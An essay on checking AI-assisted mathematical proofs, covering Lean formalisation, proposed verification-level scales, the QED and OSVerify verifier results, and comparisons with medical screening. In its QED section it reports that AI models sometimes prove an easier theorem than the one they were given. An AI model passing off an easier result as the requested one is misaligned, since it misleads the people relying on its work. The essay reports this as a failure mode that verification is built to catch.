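Mathematicians can leave almost all of the search for errors to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody needs to look for a faulty step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a formal theorem that involves subtraction may be correctly proved but differ from the theorem in the paper.

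*From Formulation to Articulation* describes several recent results in information theory that divide the work this way. In one, the mathematicians wrote the formal statements themselves, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the formal proofs under their supervision. The article also warns that the libraries a formal proof depends on can contain hard-to-find problems. Readers also need to check which results a formal proof covers. For example, OpenAI released two related AI-written papers with a formal proof for the main result of only one.

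Without a formal proof, checking a result can take longer than finding it. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, answered a question from 2012 about whether AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm that repeatedly changes the weights of its training examples, always settles into a repeating cycle of weights. Working with two AI models, Wang found a counterexample in about two weeks, but verifying it took more than a month, mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. Newer models later reduced the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions to check. Better AI can therefore reduce the work of checking a proof as well as finding it.

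Two programs, each using different algebra software, confirm the calculations in Wang's proof. They follow the same specification and share some code, so they protect against a bug in either algebra package but not a mistake in the specification. Wang's paper lists each calculation next to the step that uses it, so a person can check the connection.

Some authors publish before they have finished checking. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) presents a proof that took about three days to find with AI and another day to repair. Liu had reviewed the overall structure and the main steps but was still checking the technical parts line by line, so Liu called the paper a preliminary report.

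### Saying how well a proof has been checked

*From Formulation to Articulation* proposes that AI-assisted papers state how much checking they have had, with separate scales for reasoning and for calculations.

| Level | Reasoning (A) | Calculations (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked all the essential reasoning | The proof doesn't depend on any |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked it all | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations |
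| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone reproduced the certificate independently, or a formal proof includes it |

A result can be trusted only as far as its weakest essential part, so exact calculations can't make up for an unchecked argument that they are relevant. One of the article's examples is a paper on how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Its calculations are exact, which puts them at N-2. But the paper's author wrote that he did not fully understand the proof, so the article infers A-0 for the reasoning and treats the result as provisional.

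These levels are much more informative than "a human reviewed it", but they record who checked a proof, not how many errors such checks miss. An independent expert at A-2 may have spent an afternoon or a month checking the proof. If she asked an AI model to explain the difficult steps, she may also have been less independent of the AI that wrote it than the label suggests.

### What 17 out of 17 supports

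*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on how far experts agree with an AI checker. In the QED system, some AI agents write proofs and others verify them. The verifying agents see the finished proof but not the reasoning behind it. They compare the theorem word by word with the original problem, because AI models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one they were given. They also look up every citation and then check the argument step by step. In early attempts, when the same model wrote and verified a proof in separate calls, it often missed subtle flaws in its own work.

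The researchers tried QED on 18 research projects from seven experts or expert groups, and it solved five of the projects. One version of the verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17.

If these were independent cases, the share of passed proofs that are wrong could still be as high as 16%, because at that rate all 17 would be correct about 5% of the time (0.84¹⁷). They probably weren't independent, because QED solved so few projects that many of the 17 must have concerned the same problems. If they amount to only five independent cases, the limit rises to 45%.

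We can't calculate the verifier's miss rate from that share alone, because we don't know how many of the 214 proofs were wrong. If all 197 rejected proofs were wrong and independent, the miss rate would be below about 1.5%. But An and colleagues don't report expert reviews of the rejected proofs, so some may have been correct. Having experts read a random sample of them would help settle this, but it would take a lot of their time.

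### Filtering proofs for scarce reviewers

When most candidate proofs are wrong, a filter can save experts a lot of work even if it is far less reliable than QED's verifier appears to be. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, m the filter's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. For every valid proof that gets through, an expert has to read an average of

1 + (1 − p) × m / [p × (1 − f)]

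proofs. Nie and colleagues argue that a filter should first keep f low, because losing a rare valid proof is costly, and then make m as small as possible. Their method, OSVerify, has one AI component divide a proof into parts and propose possible errors in each. Another component judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects a proof if at least one error passes this test. The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof.

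The table applies the formula to their results on research-level problems, with f limited to 5% and 1% of candidates assumed to be valid.

| Filter | Miss rate | Proofs an expert reads per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 |
| Majority-style voting by an AI judge | 64% | 68 |
| OSVerify | 42% | 45 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 38% | 40 |

Nie and colleagues chose each filter's threshold using the same proofs on which they measured its performance, so the filters would probably do somewhat worse on new proofs. The formula also counts proofs, not the hours spent checking them. The wrong proofs that pass a filter are likely to contain subtler errors than the ones it removes. An expert may need longer to check each one and may miss more errors, especially if she and the AI find the same errors hard to see.

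Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after revision. If the 11 were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 76% of such papers contain a nontrivial mistake. Because a theorem can be true and its proof repairable even when some written steps are wrong, an organisation that counts errors in AI-written mathematics first has to decide whether it is checking the theorem or the written proof.

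### Cost, feedback and independence

The fields differ in what a check costs, how soon a checker learns that she missed something, and how independent the judges are.

| | Cost of a check | When a miss comes to light | Independence of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Under a minute per reading, about an hour per recall | Often one or two years later | High between readers who work separately, lower if they see the AI's marks |
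| Colonoscopy | Part of the procedure | Perhaps years later, or never | Low, because the doctor sees the AI's prompts while looking |
| Code | Minutes of computing for tests, more for human review | Within minutes if tests cover it, otherwise after release | Low if one AI writes both code and tests |
| Proofs that people read | Sometimes more than a month | When another reader finds the error | High if the expert had no part in the proof and doesn't rely on the same AI |
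| Proofs in Lean | Writing the formal proof, then reading its statement | At once for a faulty step, perhaps never for a wrong statement | High for the steps, but Lean can't judge the meaning |

Readings are cheap enough for screening programmes to have every mammogram read twice, but slow feedback makes it hard to know whether they should. At MASAI's rate for double reading, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will read those of about nine women who later develop an interval cancer, and some of those cancers will not have been visible on the scan. She can't learn much about her own miss rate from so few cases, so programmes need planted errors and large trials to get that information.

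Reading takes the most effort in checking mathematics, so AI is often most useful for shortening what people have to read. When Lean checks the proof, people mainly have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually short enough for two people to check. Each person could write a formal statement from the original problem without seeing the other's, and have Lean check a proof that the two are equivalent. If both read the same formal statement instead, the same wording could mislead them both.
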